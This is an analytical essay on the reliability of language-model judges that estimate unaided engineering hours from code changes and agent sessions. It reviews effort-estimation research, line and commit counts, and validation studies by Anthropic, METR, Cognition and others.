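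If engineers at an AI company differed as much as the middle half of that group, a job that takes a typical engineer 30 hours might take a fairly fast one 19 hours and a fairly slow one 48. One judge could answer 19 and another 48, and both could be right about the engineer they had in mind. Those answers differ by a factor of about 2.5, as do the highest and lowest of Epoch AI's three estimates on the median pull request. Different ideas of an "experienced engineer" could explain a gap of that size, although nobody has shown that they do. This ambiguity doesn't undermine a trend if the judge imagines the same engineer throughout, but it does undermine a level or a time savings factor, because an engineer who would have needed 19 hours without AI has saved much less time than one who would have needed 48.

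A total can also come out too low if the judge gives the most likely time for each task instead of the average. Suppose a certain kind of bug takes 4 hours to fix nine times out of ten, but 24 hours the tenth time. The most likely time is 4 hours and the average is 6. A hundred such bugs would take about 600 hours, but adding up the most likely times gives 400. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, explain that only estimates of the average outcome can safely be added up. Researchers who plan to sum judged hours should therefore ask for the average time that many such engineers would need.

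### Estimating after the work is done

Planners forget parts of the work and underestimate unexpected problems, which are among the main causes of overruns. A judge that reads finished code can see the tests and error handling that a planner might have left out, so it should be less likely than a planner to underestimate large, visible changes.

For work that leaves little trace, the error may go the other way. Jørgensen notes that people have *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see causes and effects as more obvious once they know what happened. A two-line bug fix looks easy once somebody has found the right lines, even if an engineer forecasting the same job would have allowed several days for the search. Hindsight could therefore make estimates too low for difficult investigations while reducing the optimism about large features.

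Forecasts can also look more accurate than they are, because they influence the work. A team that has promised to finish in 40 hours can simplify a feature to meet the target, or spend spare hours polishing it. An estimate made after the work can't influence it, so the average error of 20% to 30% in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review is a poor guide to how accurate a model judge could be.

People seem to compress their estimates of task length even after doing the task. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks under two minutes and underestimate long ones, whether they were predicting the duration or remembering it. This is the most direct evidence that a model judge could also compress its estimates, but the tasks were very short, and a model judge has no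 memory of doing the work.

Familiarity can also shorten estimates. In a study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, pianists estimated how long it would take to play pieces of music. Their estimates were 48% too high for recently learned pieces but 19% too low for pieces they knew extremely well. One explanation is that people think of a familiar task as a few large chunks and overlook the details. The pianists were still more accurate about the pieces they knew best, and closely relevant experience usually improves estimates in professional work. Engineers who know a codebase well are therefore the best people to ask for comparison estimates, though their answers may be somewhat low.

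Outsiders are sometimes less realistic than the people doing the work. In another experiment, teams of two or four people predicted how long they would need to build a Lego model, counting everyone's time. The four-person teams took 75% longer than they had predicted, and 140% longer than students who were only judging the teams had predicted. These outsiders thought more about the advantages of cooperation than about the time people would spend coordinating. Epoch AI avoids this error by asking about one engineer working alone. But if a pull request would have needed several people without AI, the judged hours leave out the time those people would have spent coordinating.

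Recorded times can contain human judgement too. The Shape of Code's *When task time measurements are not reported by developers* (2025) notes that most task times are reported by developers, and that people tend to round to figures such as 15, 30 or 60 minutes. The post instead uses a log of 7.8 million actions by 144 professional developers in Visual Studio, a programming tool. Rounding can account for much of the apparent error on a ten-minute job, though it matters little for one that took days. Times that developers enter in a timesheet from memory at the end of the week are themselves estimates.

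## Why the size of a code change is a poor guide to effort

The easiest way to estimate the effort behind a code change is to have a program count its lines, which requires no judgement. For decades, companies estimated the cost of software from its expected number of lines. Model judges are supposed to do better by reading the code and working out how hard it was to write. But longer changes are often harder to write, so a judge's estimates could be plausible even if they were based mostly on length.

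### Size in the classic formulas

Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in 1981. The basic version calculates effort from the number of lines and the type of project:

effort in person-months = *a* × (thousands of lines)^*b*

A person-month is one person working full time for a month. For a simple project, in which a small team writes a familiar kind of software, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05. For a tightly constrained project, such as software that must run on particular hardware, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 1.2. A simple project of 10,000 lines therefore takes 2.4 × 10^1.05, or about 27 person-months, and a tightly constrained one of the same length takes 3.6 × 10^1.2, or about 57. Going from a simple project to a tightly constrained one raises this estimate about as much as doubling the amount of code.

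Other researchers fitted the same kind of formula to other projects and got different constants. Course slides from James Madison University list two such formulas. For 10,000 lines, Walston and Felix's 1977 formula gives 5.2 × 10^0.91, or about 42 person-months, while Basili and Freburger's 1981 formula gives 1.38 × 10^0.93, or about 12. Formulas of this kind also differ on whether large programs take more effort per line than small ones (*b* above 1) or less (*b* below 1).

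The constants depend on the projects they came from. According to The Shape of Code's *Another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021), COCOMO's came from 63 programs, written at a time when programmers wrote most software more or less from scratch. For the invented engineer's 900-line change, the simple version of the formula gives about two person-months, or more than 300 hours, compared with the model judge's estimate of 30 hours. The formula estimates effort for whole projects, including planning and documentation, so it is no use for a single change.

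Such formulas can also fail badly on whole projects. *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (Kemerer, 1986) tested four models, including COCOMO, on 15 completed business projects from one consulting firm. The models' average errors ranged from 85% to 772% of the actual effort, and many were between 500% and 600%. An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so errors that large mean the models often gave several times the true effort. The errors were this large even though Kemerer used the line counts of the finished programs, which a planner would have had to guess.

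Local calibration, which means adjusting a model to an organisation's own records, made a large difference. When Kemerer fitted a straight line between each model's estimates and the actual effort, the best model explained 88% of the variation. That figure is somewhat inflated because the line was fitted to the same 15 projects, but the result still shows that a model's estimates can be wrong by a large multiple and rank projects well. Calibration helped less with COCOMO II, a later version that also accounts for factors such as staff turnover. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, report that its estimates were within 30% of the actual effort for 75% of the projects used to build it, and for 80% with local calibration.

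Calibration works only while the relationship between code size and effort stays the same. A company that calibrated a formula on code people wrote by hand in 2023 could not trust it for code that agents wrote in 2026.

*Function points* are meant to measure the size of software by what it does instead of how long it is. An analyst counts inputs, outputs, queries, internal files and connections to other systems. Writing the same feature in twice as many lines doesn't raise the count, so function points would be useful for comparing people's code with an agent's. But Boehm and Valerdi note that they suit business software better than scientific or control software, where more of the difficulty is in the internal logic. A bug fix may also add no function points, however long it took.

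### From whole projects to single changes

Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, estimated the effort each change took in the software of 5ESS, a telephone switching system. Nobody had recorded the effort for each change, but timesheets gave each developer's total effort per month, and change records showed which changes the developer had open that month. Graves and Mockus first divided each month's effort equally among the open changes. They then fitted a formula that predicted a change's effort from its size, purpose, date and developer, adjusted the division to match the formula, and rescaled it to match the timesheets. They repeated these three steps until the estimates stabilized.

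Graves and Mockus studied 2,794 changes by 11 experienced developers, measuring size by the number of separate edits in a change. Effort grew with size to the power of 0.26, so a change ten times as large took only about 1.8 times as much effort. Fixing a bug also took about 1.8 times as much effort as adding new functions with a change of the same size, so an addition had to be about ten times as large as a bug fix to take the same effort. They suggest that large changes are mostly straightforward, while a small one may require a long search for the right place to make it.

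These figures are inferences, and the only check on the estimates for individual changes was a survey in which seven of the developers rated some of their own changes as easy, medium or hard. The estimates clearly separated the hard changes from the others, but not the easy from the medium.

An exponent of 0.26 for individual changes can be consistent with COCOMO, in which a project's effort is nearly proportional to its size. In a later paper, *Identifying Productivity Drivers by Modeling Work Units Using Partial Data*, Graves and Mockus explain that a project is a mixture of many small changes. A project with twice as many changes has about twice as much code and takes about twice as much effort, even if size is a poor guide to the effort of any one change. If lines followed the same rule as edits, ten separate changes of 100 lines would take about 5.5 times as much effort as one change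 of 1,000 lines, and adding up lines would miss the difference.

Graves and Mockus also found that a change took about 20% more effort than a similar one begun a year earlier, with a plausible range of 5% to 39%. They attribute this to the code becoming harder to change. In such a codebase, the number of lines per day could stay the same while the work became harder.

### Counting commits

Counting commits avoids rewarding verbose code, but the amount of work in a commit depends on each project's practices. Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022), in *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software*, surveyed developers in six large open-source projects and received 1,028 replies. For each project, they looked for the number of commits in six months that best separated full-time developers from everyone else.

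| Project | Commits in six months that mark a full-time developer |
|---|---|
| OpenStack | 12 |
| Moodle | 14 |
| Linux | 17 |
| WebKit | 16–19 |
| Ceph | 24 |
| MediaWiki | 36–37 |

In two weeks, a full-time developer at the threshold makes about one commit in OpenStack and about three in MediaWiki. Robles and colleagues think code review explains much of the difference. The four projects with the lowest thresholds review code strictly and usually squash each reviewed change into one commit, so each commit represents more work. If a team changed these habits, its commit count could triple without anyone doing more work. The researchers had no timesheets to check their figures against and relied on developers' own descriptions of how much they worked.

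The method estimates how much time people spent, not how long the work would have taken without AI. Everyone above the threshold counts as one full-time person, however many commits they make. An engineer who merges five times as much with AI would still count as one person, so the method can't detect the speedup.

Commit counts have also risen too fast to be a stable measure of work. Anthropic reports that GitHub had about a billion commits in 2025, but 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Human effort can't have risen anywhere near 14-fold. A commit threshold set before coding agents would now misclassify many people as full-time developers.

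### Lines, complexity and recorded effort

*Is lines of code a good measure of effort in effort-aware models?* (Shihab, Kamei and colleagues, 2013) used four open-source projects with recorded effort, which most studies of lines and effort have to infer. A combination of size, complexity and *churn* (how much the code had changed) matched the recorded effort better than lines alone. Compared with the paper's best predictor, line counts underestimated effort by about 66%. But lines gave much the same results as the richer measures for choosing which files were most worth checking for bugs.

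The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Lines of code are useful* defends line counts, citing several studies in which they predicted outcomes as well as more elaborate complexity measures did. In one study of more than 70,000 small C programs, line count correlated at about 0.8 with two standard complexity measures. This doesn't contradict Shihab and colleagues, since predicting how many changes a program will need differs from predicting how many hours somebody spent on it. But the correlation does mean that length and complexity are hard to tell apart in ordinary code, so a judge that responded only to length would often seem to be responding to difficulty.

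### What the diff leaves out

A *diff* lists the lines that a change adds and removes, and much of the work behind the change may leave no trace in it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. The search took about two hours and, according to Anthropic, would normally have taken two to three days, but the fix for such a problem could be a single line.

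Failed attempts don't show up in the final change either, and research has even more of this hidden work. A researcher might run 20 experiments to choose one number in a settings file, or spend a week showing that an idea doesn't work and merge no code.

Developers write few lines of code while reading and reviewing other people's work. An earlier study of the organisation that Graves and Mockus examined found that only 47% of developers' effort went into coding changes. AI may increase the share spent on review. Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code, so an engineer could spend more hours reading code, which a line count doesn't measure.

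Cognition measured how much this missing information matters by comparing several predictors with users' estimates of how long sessions with its coding agent would have taken by hand. Total lines added and deleted explained 27% of the variation in users' estimates on a logarithmic scale. An estimator that saw only the agent's edits did better, though Cognition gives no number for it, and one that saw the whole session did best, explaining 54%. The gap between 27% and 54% is only approximate, because the first figure comes from the 129 sessions with line counts and the second from all 233 in the evaluation set.

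METR compared line counts with hours estimated by a model rather than by people. For one member of its staff in January 2026, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the model's daily estimates. Adding the number of issues the person had worked on barely increased that share. METR points out that lines vary in difficulty, that some code never gets committed, and that people don't always commit work on the day they do it.

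Nobody recorded how long the work would have taken without AI, so the 46% cannot show how accurate the judge was. The other 54% could reflect real differences in difficulty, errors by the judge, or work and commits falling on different days. Some of the 46% could also be error, because the judge could see the code changes and may have given longer ones more time simply because they were longer.

### How AI changes the relation

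A formula that estimates effort well from the size of handwritten changes could fail on code written by agents, which can use more lines for the same result. The best evidence is from METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly decided whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Kwa compared the lines added by the ten developers who had completed tasks both with AI allowed and without. Tasks with AI allowed had about 1.83 times as many added lines, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57, though Kwa calls the central estimate sketchy. The developers used models that are now old, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra code was tests, comments or longer ways of writing the same thing.

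These kinds of extra code should affect judged hours differently. A comment that restates the next line takes a person seconds to write, so a good judge should hardly count it. A test takes longer, so extra tests should raise judged hours, even if an engineer working by hand would have skipped them.

Rewrites also raise line counts. A person with a 600-line file that needs a small correction will usually edit a few lines, while an agent can easily replace the whole file. METR and Cognition both count additions and deletions together, so replacing 600 lines with 600 new ones counts as 1,200. Some rewrites are worthwhile, such as cleanup that a team has put off for years, but a useless rewrite of the same size adds just as much to the count.

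### Anthropic's eightfold rise

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but the introduction to the same article gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Anthropic says output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which should give nearly the same result as 2024 alone if output was flat. The multiple also depends on who is counted. According to Kwa, Anthropic's chart includes anyone who contributed code in the previous 12 months, even people who write code only occasionally.

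Anthropic itself says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which makes deliberate padding less likely, but agents can write long code even when nobody asks them to.

Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's central estimate for longer code leaves a rise of about 4.4 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. Output was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models also do not seem to Kwa much more long-winded than the ones they replaced. This argument is reasonable but relies on anecdotes, and Kwa adds that code could become more bloated if people no longer have time to read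 it.

Even if agents wrote as concisely as people, the effort behind eight times as many lines would depend on how the lines were divided among changes. If engineers merged eight times as many changes of the same size and difficulty, the unaided time would also rise eightfold. If they merged the same number of changes, each eight times as large, Graves and Mockus's exponent would give a rise of only about 1.7 times (8^0.26). The exponent comes from telephone software in the 1990s and may not apply to Anthropic, but the two results differ enough that a company that reports lines per engineer should also report the number and typical size of the changes.

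### Does the judge look at difficulty?

METR, like Epoch AI, tells its judge not to rely on the amount of code, and to consider whether an experienced engineer would find the change simple or complex. The instruction is right, since Graves and Mockus's results show that size can be badly misleading for single changes. It should help most with the cases listed in Epoch AI's prompt, such as mechanical renaming and generated files, which are easy to recognise.

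It is less clear that the instruction helps with ordinary code that is longer than it needs to be. A judge would have to notice that 400 plausible lines could have been 200, then estimate how much extra time the longer version would take to write. The instruction also can't help a judge account for investigation that nobody described. Epoch AI's judges receive the number of changed lines in each file, which is the information they should treat with caution.

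The judge shouldn't ignore length completely, because writing more code usually takes longer. But its estimates should increase with length only as much as the time needed without AI does. Epoch AI's published checks don't test whether the estimates meet this standard.

Researchers could test whether the judge relies on code length by changing the length without changing the work. They could take a finished pull request and add comments that restate the code, or spread the same logic over more lines, then give both versions to the judge in separate conversations. If the additions would take an engineer ten minutes to type and the estimate rises from 10 hours to 15, the judge is responding to length. Researchers could also leave the code unchanged and remove the line counts from the input or replace them with false ones, which should barely change the estimates if the judge isn't relying on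 size.

Passing these tests would show that padding doesn't inflate the judge's estimates, but not that the estimates reflect difficulty. To test that, researchers need timed changes that people made without AI. They could pair changes of similar length that took very different amounts of time, such as a two-hour addition and a two-day bug fix, and check whether the judge's estimate is higher for the one that took longer. With a larger set, they could fit a simple formula that predicts recorded time from line counts, then check whether adding the judge's estimate improves predictions for changes not used in the fit. If it doesn't, the judge is no better than a line count for that kind of work.

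## Checking the judge against people's estimates and recorded time

To test a model judge, researchers need an *answer key*, a figure for each task that they trust more than the judge's estimate. The published tests use four kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest: time recorded while people worked without AI, estimates by the people who did the work, estimates by other experts, and agreement between models.

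### What each answer key can confirm

Recorded time on tasks done without AI is the strongest check on the judge because it measures what the judge is estimating. With enough timed tasks, it can show whether the judge's estimates are right on average and whether they rank the tasks correctly.

*What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually careful method that Meta uses to measure the active time its engineers spend on each proposed code change. Software on the engineer's computer logs which program is in use and whether anyone is typing or moving the mouse. When the engineer saves a commit, the system assigns it the active time leading up to it, excluding breaks. Beller and colleagues checked the calculated times against screen recordings of about 20 changes and found they were within 5% on average.

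Even this record is a minimum, because it leaves out sketching on paper, meetings, and coding that is never committed. A judge told to include design time should therefore give somewhat higher figures. The recorded time also reflects unaided work only if the engineer didn't use AI.

The people who did the work know things that the code doesn't show, such as the two-day search behind a two-line fix. They also seem to know fairly well how long they spent. Meta asked engineers how long 968 changes had taken, just after they had finished them, and their answers were only slightly higher than the measured times. But people who worked with AI have to guess how long the job would have taken without it, and such guesses are open to the usual biases of human estimates. If a judge agrees with them, it probably ranks tasks as an informed person would, but its estimates could still be too high or too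 low overall.

Other experts usually have to work from the same code or description as the judge. Their estimates can confirm that the judge reads code much as an experienced engineer does, but the experts and the judge can still make the same mistake, such as taking the two-line fix for a ten-minute job.

Agreement between models shows only that the estimates are stable. Estimates from Epoch AI's three judges had log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, although they often differed by more than a factor of two for the same pull request. Anthropic compared several wordings of its prompt on 1,800 conversations and found log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation between Claude's estimates and logged working time, measured on a different set of tasks, was about half as high.

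### A test on 1,000 tickets

That comparison, from November 2025, used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. The tasks came from JIRA, a program where teams keep a *ticket* for each bug or feature. Each ticket had a developer's initial estimate and the time developers later logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only each ticket's title and description.

| Estimator | Log correlation with logged time | Rank correlation with logged time |
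|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks, not the size of the differences between them. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude's estimates are only slightly less informative than the developers' is fair for the order, but generous for how much longer one task took than another. Squaring the log correlations shows that the developers' estimates explain about 45% of the variation in logged time on a logarithmic scale, and Claude's about 21%. The developers had a large advantage, since they knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

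For the last row, Anthropic put ten tickets with their logged times into the prompt. This barely changed the log correlation and made the ranking worse. Claude tended to overestimate, so the main benefit of examples might be to bring its estimates down overall, which neither correlation would show.

Claude's estimates were also much more compressed than the developers'. This may be partly because the tasks were sorted by logged time, and partly because Claude was sensibly cautious, since a ticket's title often gives little reason to guess far from the average. A judge that can read the finished code has more information, so its estimates could be less compressed, but this test can't show whether they would be.

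The test also used a different procedure from Anthropic's main analysis. For the tickets, Claude gave only a number. For the 100,000 conversations, it read the whole exchange and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before giving its estimate. The extra information should help, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate those estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Sonnet 4, so current models may do better than both.

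### How reliable are the logged times?

Anthropic doesn't name its dataset. The closest match is *JOSSE* (2022), short for JIRA Open-Source Software Effort, a University of Glasgow collection of tasks from the Apache, JBoss and Spring projects. Every task has a figure for actual effort, and 19% also have an expert's estimate. According to an earlier release, *JOSSE* (2021), the Glasgow researchers needed public tasks with expert estimates to test whether a crowd could estimate as well as experts. The match is only probable, because *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) also contains effort estimates for some of its more than 500,000 JIRA issues from 44 projects.

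Both collections predate coding agents. The test's main strength is therefore that, if Anthropic used either one, the logged times are close to how long the work took without AI help.

The recorded times may be inaccurate because developers normally enter their own hours into JIRA, and they round or misremember. A developer who estimated four hours and finished roughly on time may simply log four hours. That habit would make the developers' estimates look more accurate than they were, and would overstate how much better they were than Claude's. The Glasgow researchers applied six procedures to improve the quality of their data, but these could not recover hours that developers didn't log.

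Random logging errors make every estimator look worse, just as inconsistent human estimates do. If these logging errors account for 30% of the variation in logged time on a logarithmic scale, a judge whose log correlation with the true times was 0.55 would have a log correlation of only 0.46 with the logged times. Claude's real accuracy on these tickets could therefore be somewhat better than it appears.

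The error could also go in the other direction. The tickets were probably public before Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its training data may have included some of them along with their logged hours. A log correlation of 0.46 suggests that the model didn't memorize many of them.

### Asking the people who used the agent

METR and Cognition gave their judges much more to read, but nobody had timed the same work without AI, so both organisations had to ask people for estimates.

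In METR's February 2026 study, four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own Claude Code sessions would have taken by hand. One staff member estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The log correlation of 0.83 between the judge's estimates and the staff's comes from these 34 sessions, less than 1% of the 5,305 that METR scored.

Most of the judge's errors were overestimates, and METR suggests several reasons besides its staff's specialisation. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It could also count a task twice if the user gave up and started again in a new session. METR never checked how well the judge separated successful work from failed work, which was supposed to count for nothing.

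METR also asked several staff members at the end of a working day how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every answer was below the time savings factor calculated from the judge's estimates. This is consistent with the judge's estimates being too high, though the staff members' answers are also guesses.

A twofold error in the judge's estimates would matter a great deal. METR's range of 1.5 to 13 allows for day-to-day variation, and its central figures for the seven people run from 2.1 to 11.6. If the judge's estimates were all double what they should be, the top central figure would fall to 5.8 and the bottom one to about 1, meaning AI had saved that person no time. METR says only that the method should help to tell a factor of 1 from a factor of 10 or 100.

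The person with the highest factor used Claude Code for about 11 hours on each of 26 days, which implies that the judge's estimates added up to roughly 130 hours of work a day. In one session, this person asked the agent in two messages to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes without AI, 196 times as long as the person had spent. Such sessions alone don't explain the high average, since METR found that this person's mean and median factors per session were fairly close. But the key has 34 answers, so METR can't have tested the judge on many sessions of this kind.

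Cognition published a larger test in June 2026. It asked 126 users at its corporate customers how long the work done in 258 sessions with its coding agent, Devin, would have taken without the agent. Cognition used 25 of the sessions to develop its prompt and the other 233 to test it. The log correlation between the judge's estimates and the users' was 0.74, and about half of the judge's estimates were within a factor of two.

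Unlike METR's judge, Cognition's consistently gave too few hours, so Cognition corrected its estimates with a formula:

*h* = 2.28 × *m*^0.923

Here *m* is the model's raw estimate in hours and *h* is the corrected one. A raw estimate of 1 hour becomes 2.3 hours, and 10 hours becomes 19. Because the exponent is slightly below 1, longer estimates are multiplied by a slightly smaller factor. Multiplying every estimate by 2.08 worked almost as well.

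Cognition describes the corrected estimates as roughly unbiased but doesn't say which sessions it used to fit the formula. If it used the 233 test sessions, the lack of bias follows from the fitting and is little evidence of how the formula would do on new sessions.

The correction is also where Cognition's commercial interest matters most. Cognition sells the agent whose output it measures, and the formula roughly doubles the hours credited to that agent. The only evidence for doubling them is customers' memories of their sessions and their guesses about doing the work by hand. Some customers answered in video interviews, knowing they were talking to Cognition. The company acknowledges this problem and adds that the volunteers may have been keener users than most.

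Other choices lowered Cognition's figures. Its judge excludes work that users did before asking the agent, such as planning how to fix a bug. The users' total was still 1.4 times the judge's corrected total, mainly because of how errors combine when estimates are added up, and Cognition did not adjust its figures to close that gap.

About half of the remaining disagreement came from lasting differences between users, either in how they estimate or in how fast they work. The judge can't predict these differences without information about who did the work. They matter less for a total over thousands of users than for small groups such as METR's seven staff members or Epoch AI's 41 contributors, who may all work faster than the engineer assumed in the judge's estimates.

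METR's estimates were too high and Cognition's were too low. These results don't contradict each other, because the two used different models, prompts and sessions, but they do mean that a correction worked out for one judge can't be applied to another. Neither result justifies halving or doubling Epoch AI's estimates, for example.

### Asking a panel of experts

*Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024), a Stanford University study, tested estimates made from code changes alone, as Epoch AI's largely are. Ten Java programmers with more than ten years' experience each examined 70 commits and estimated how many hours they would need to write each one, first without and then with debugging and testing. A program's predictions of their average estimates had a correlation with the actual averages of 0.82 for writing time and 0.86 for total time.

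The program uses a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, rather than a language model. It works from measurements such as the number of lines changed and the complexity of the code. The result shows that code contains enough information to predict experts' judgments of it. Nobody recorded how long the commits had taken, so the paper's claim that the program estimates time with "a high degree of accuracy" goes further than the evidence.

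The experts agreed with one another less than the paper's reliability figure suggests. The paper reports 0.82 for their estimates of total time, where 1 would be perfect, but that is the reliability of the average of all ten experts. By the standard formula, a single expert's estimates would have a reliability of only about 0.31. The ten-expert average is therefore a reasonable reference for checking the judge, though estimates from only one or two experts would be a poor one.

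The test may also have been easy. According to the paper, the researchers trained the program on nine experts' answers and tested it on the tenth's, repeating this for each expert. The training data would then have included other experts' answers for the same commits used in the test, so the program could do well without being able to judge a new commit. The shortest answer the experts could give was 1 hour, so the study can't show whether the program distinguishes a five-minute commit from a fifty-minute one.

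In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers*, Denisov-Blanch (2025) reports a correlation above 0.85 for total time and mentions significant improvements since the group's paper. The correlation is still measured against a panel of experts.

Wright and Ziegler tested their 2019 program against coding time that they had inferred from the pattern of each developer's commits instead of asking anyone. The inferred times don't depend on memory, but they exclude planning and are themselves a model's output.

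### Why the correlations can't be compared

| Study | What the estimator used | Answer key | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Title and description of a ticket | Logged time | 1,000 tickets | 0.46 |
| METR | Shortened transcript of a session | Staff estimates | 34 sessions | 0.83 |
| Cognition | Full session and information about the codebase | Users' estimates | 233 sessions | 0.74 |
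| *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* | Measurements of a code change | Average of ten experts | 70 commits | 0.86 |

The studies differ in too many ways to rank the methods by the correlations in the last column. METR notes that its correlation of 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 Anthropic reported for developers, and Cognition attributes its lead over Anthropic to having much richer information about each task. Richer information probably does help, since Cognition's estimator did worse when it saw only the agent's edits, but comparing correlations across these studies doesn't show how much.

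One difference is how widely the tasks vary in length. If a judge's typical error is a factor of two and the tasks also typically differ from the average by a factor of two, its log correlation will be about 0.71. If the tasks typically differ by a factor of five, the correlation will be about 0.92, even though the judge's errors are the same size. A set that mixes ten-minute fixes with week-long projects will therefore make any judge look more accurate.

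Logged time is also more independent of the judge than people's estimates are. METR's staff and METR's judge both looked at work that an agent had produced. If a long and polished result makes a job seem bigger than it was, both estimates will rise, which increases the correlation without making either estimate more accurate. Logged time doesn't depend on how the result looks, so a log correlation of 0.46 with logged time might reflect as much skill as a considerably higher one with people's estimates.

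Chance also affects the results of the smaller studies. With 34 sessions, a log correlation of 0.83 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is greater, because at most five people supplied the estimates and each person's errors are likely to be similar across sessions. Cognition's 0.74 is well within that interval. To find out which judge is better, researchers would have to run both on the same tasks with the same key.

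### From handwritten code to AI research code

Even a judge that passes a timed test on handwritten code could still fail on an agent's.

The amount of hidden work behind code may differ between people and agents. A person who writes 400 lines of difficult code has usually also spent time on dead ends and debugging, and a good judge will allow for that. If an agent takes 400 lines to do what a person would have done in 200, the same allowance will be too large. Agents also make it practical to produce bigger changes than almost anything people used to write in one go, so a judge may have to estimate far outside the range of any timed test. People can't easily make up for the missing timings with their own estimates, because they would never have attempted such changes without AI and have no experience of making them by hand.

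One way to check the judge is to time an engineer doing a task by hand, have an agent do the same task separately, and have the judge estimate the hours for each version. The agent's version may deserve a higher estimate if it includes more tests. But if the judge's estimate is close to the recorded time for the engineer's version and several times higher for the agent's, and extra tests can't explain the difference, the judge is responding to the way agents write.

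The most relevant test of the claim that AI is speeding up AI research would compare estimates made from diffs of AI research code with the recorded time people took to do the same work unaided. No known test does this. Anthropic had logged times, but its judge saw no code and the tasks came from general open-source software. The Stanford researchers used code changes but had no recorded times. METR's staff do work related to AI research, but its judge read transcripts and was checked against other estimates. Cognition tested an estimator that saw only edits, but compared its results with customers' guesses about corporate software.

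Epoch AI's figures therefore have not been directly validated. Even a successful test on the Codex repository would only partly validate them, because Codex is a software product and its code may be quite unlike the scripts and settings files that researchers use to run experiments.

Some companies may already have most of what such a test requires. Beller and colleagues report that Meta's system covers more than 95% of eligible code changes. They used it to compare programming tools and don't report trying a model judge on the data. If Meta can identify changes that its AI researchers wrote without AI, it could have a judge estimate the time each change took from its diff, then compare the estimates with the measured times.

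## Errors of the model judge, and which of them cancel in a trend

Nobody has checked judged hours for AI research code against recorded time, but a trend can be right even if the hours are wrong. The best defence of the method is that an error which multiplies every estimate by the same factor cancels when researchers compare one year with another. In general:

measured growth = true growth × (error now ÷ error then)

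Here "error" means the judged hours divided by the hours the work would take without AI. If a team's true output triples while the error rises from 2 to 3, its measured output grows 4.5-fold.

The defence therefore works only if the error stays constant over time. The error also can't depend on task length or on whether a person or an agent wrote the code, because both can change over time and the error would change with them.

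METR's judge usually gave too many hours, probably partly because METR's staff specialise in their work. That should inflate the estimates by roughly the same factor every year, so it should largely cancel in a trend. But the judge could also miscount failed and repeated sessions, and a more reliable agent would leave fewer of those. The overestimate would then shrink over time, making the measured growth too low.

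### Compression and splitting

Compression cancels in a trend only if tasks stay the same length. Suppose a judge's estimates equal the true hours to the power 0.8. It is right about 1-hour code changes, but it gives an 8-hour change only 8^0.8, or 5.3 hours. If the engineer delivers the same work as two 4-hour changes, the judged total is 6.1 hours. Four 2-hour changes get 7.0 hours, and eight 1-hour changes get 8. A team that only switched from one large pull request to eight small ones would seem to have raised its output by half.

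Splitting work into smaller changes can also push a day over a threshold. The judge estimates 15 hours for a single change that would take 30 hours without AI, but a total of 24 hours for ten 3-hour changes. If one person commits all ten on the same day, Epoch AI counts that day as beyond human capacity.

If tasks get longer, compression makes judged hours grow less than actual hours. When a team makes the same number of changes but each takes four times as long, judged hours rise only threefold, whereas they correctly rise fourfold when the team makes four times as many changes of the same length.

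Anthropic found marked compression when it tested the estimates on tickets, and warned that true differences between tasks may be larger than it reports. It still considers the estimates useful for tracking changes over time, but that use is safe only while the typical task length stays about the same.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need for bug fixes and other tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose annotators had sorted the tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely separated the longer bands, even though the prompt included example tasks of different lengths. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the same models ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated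 the hours. Part of the overestimate may arise because the comparison times came from the first people to solve each challenge in a competition, who were presumably fast. But if a judge's error differs between bug fixes and security work, it will change when a team moves from one to the other.

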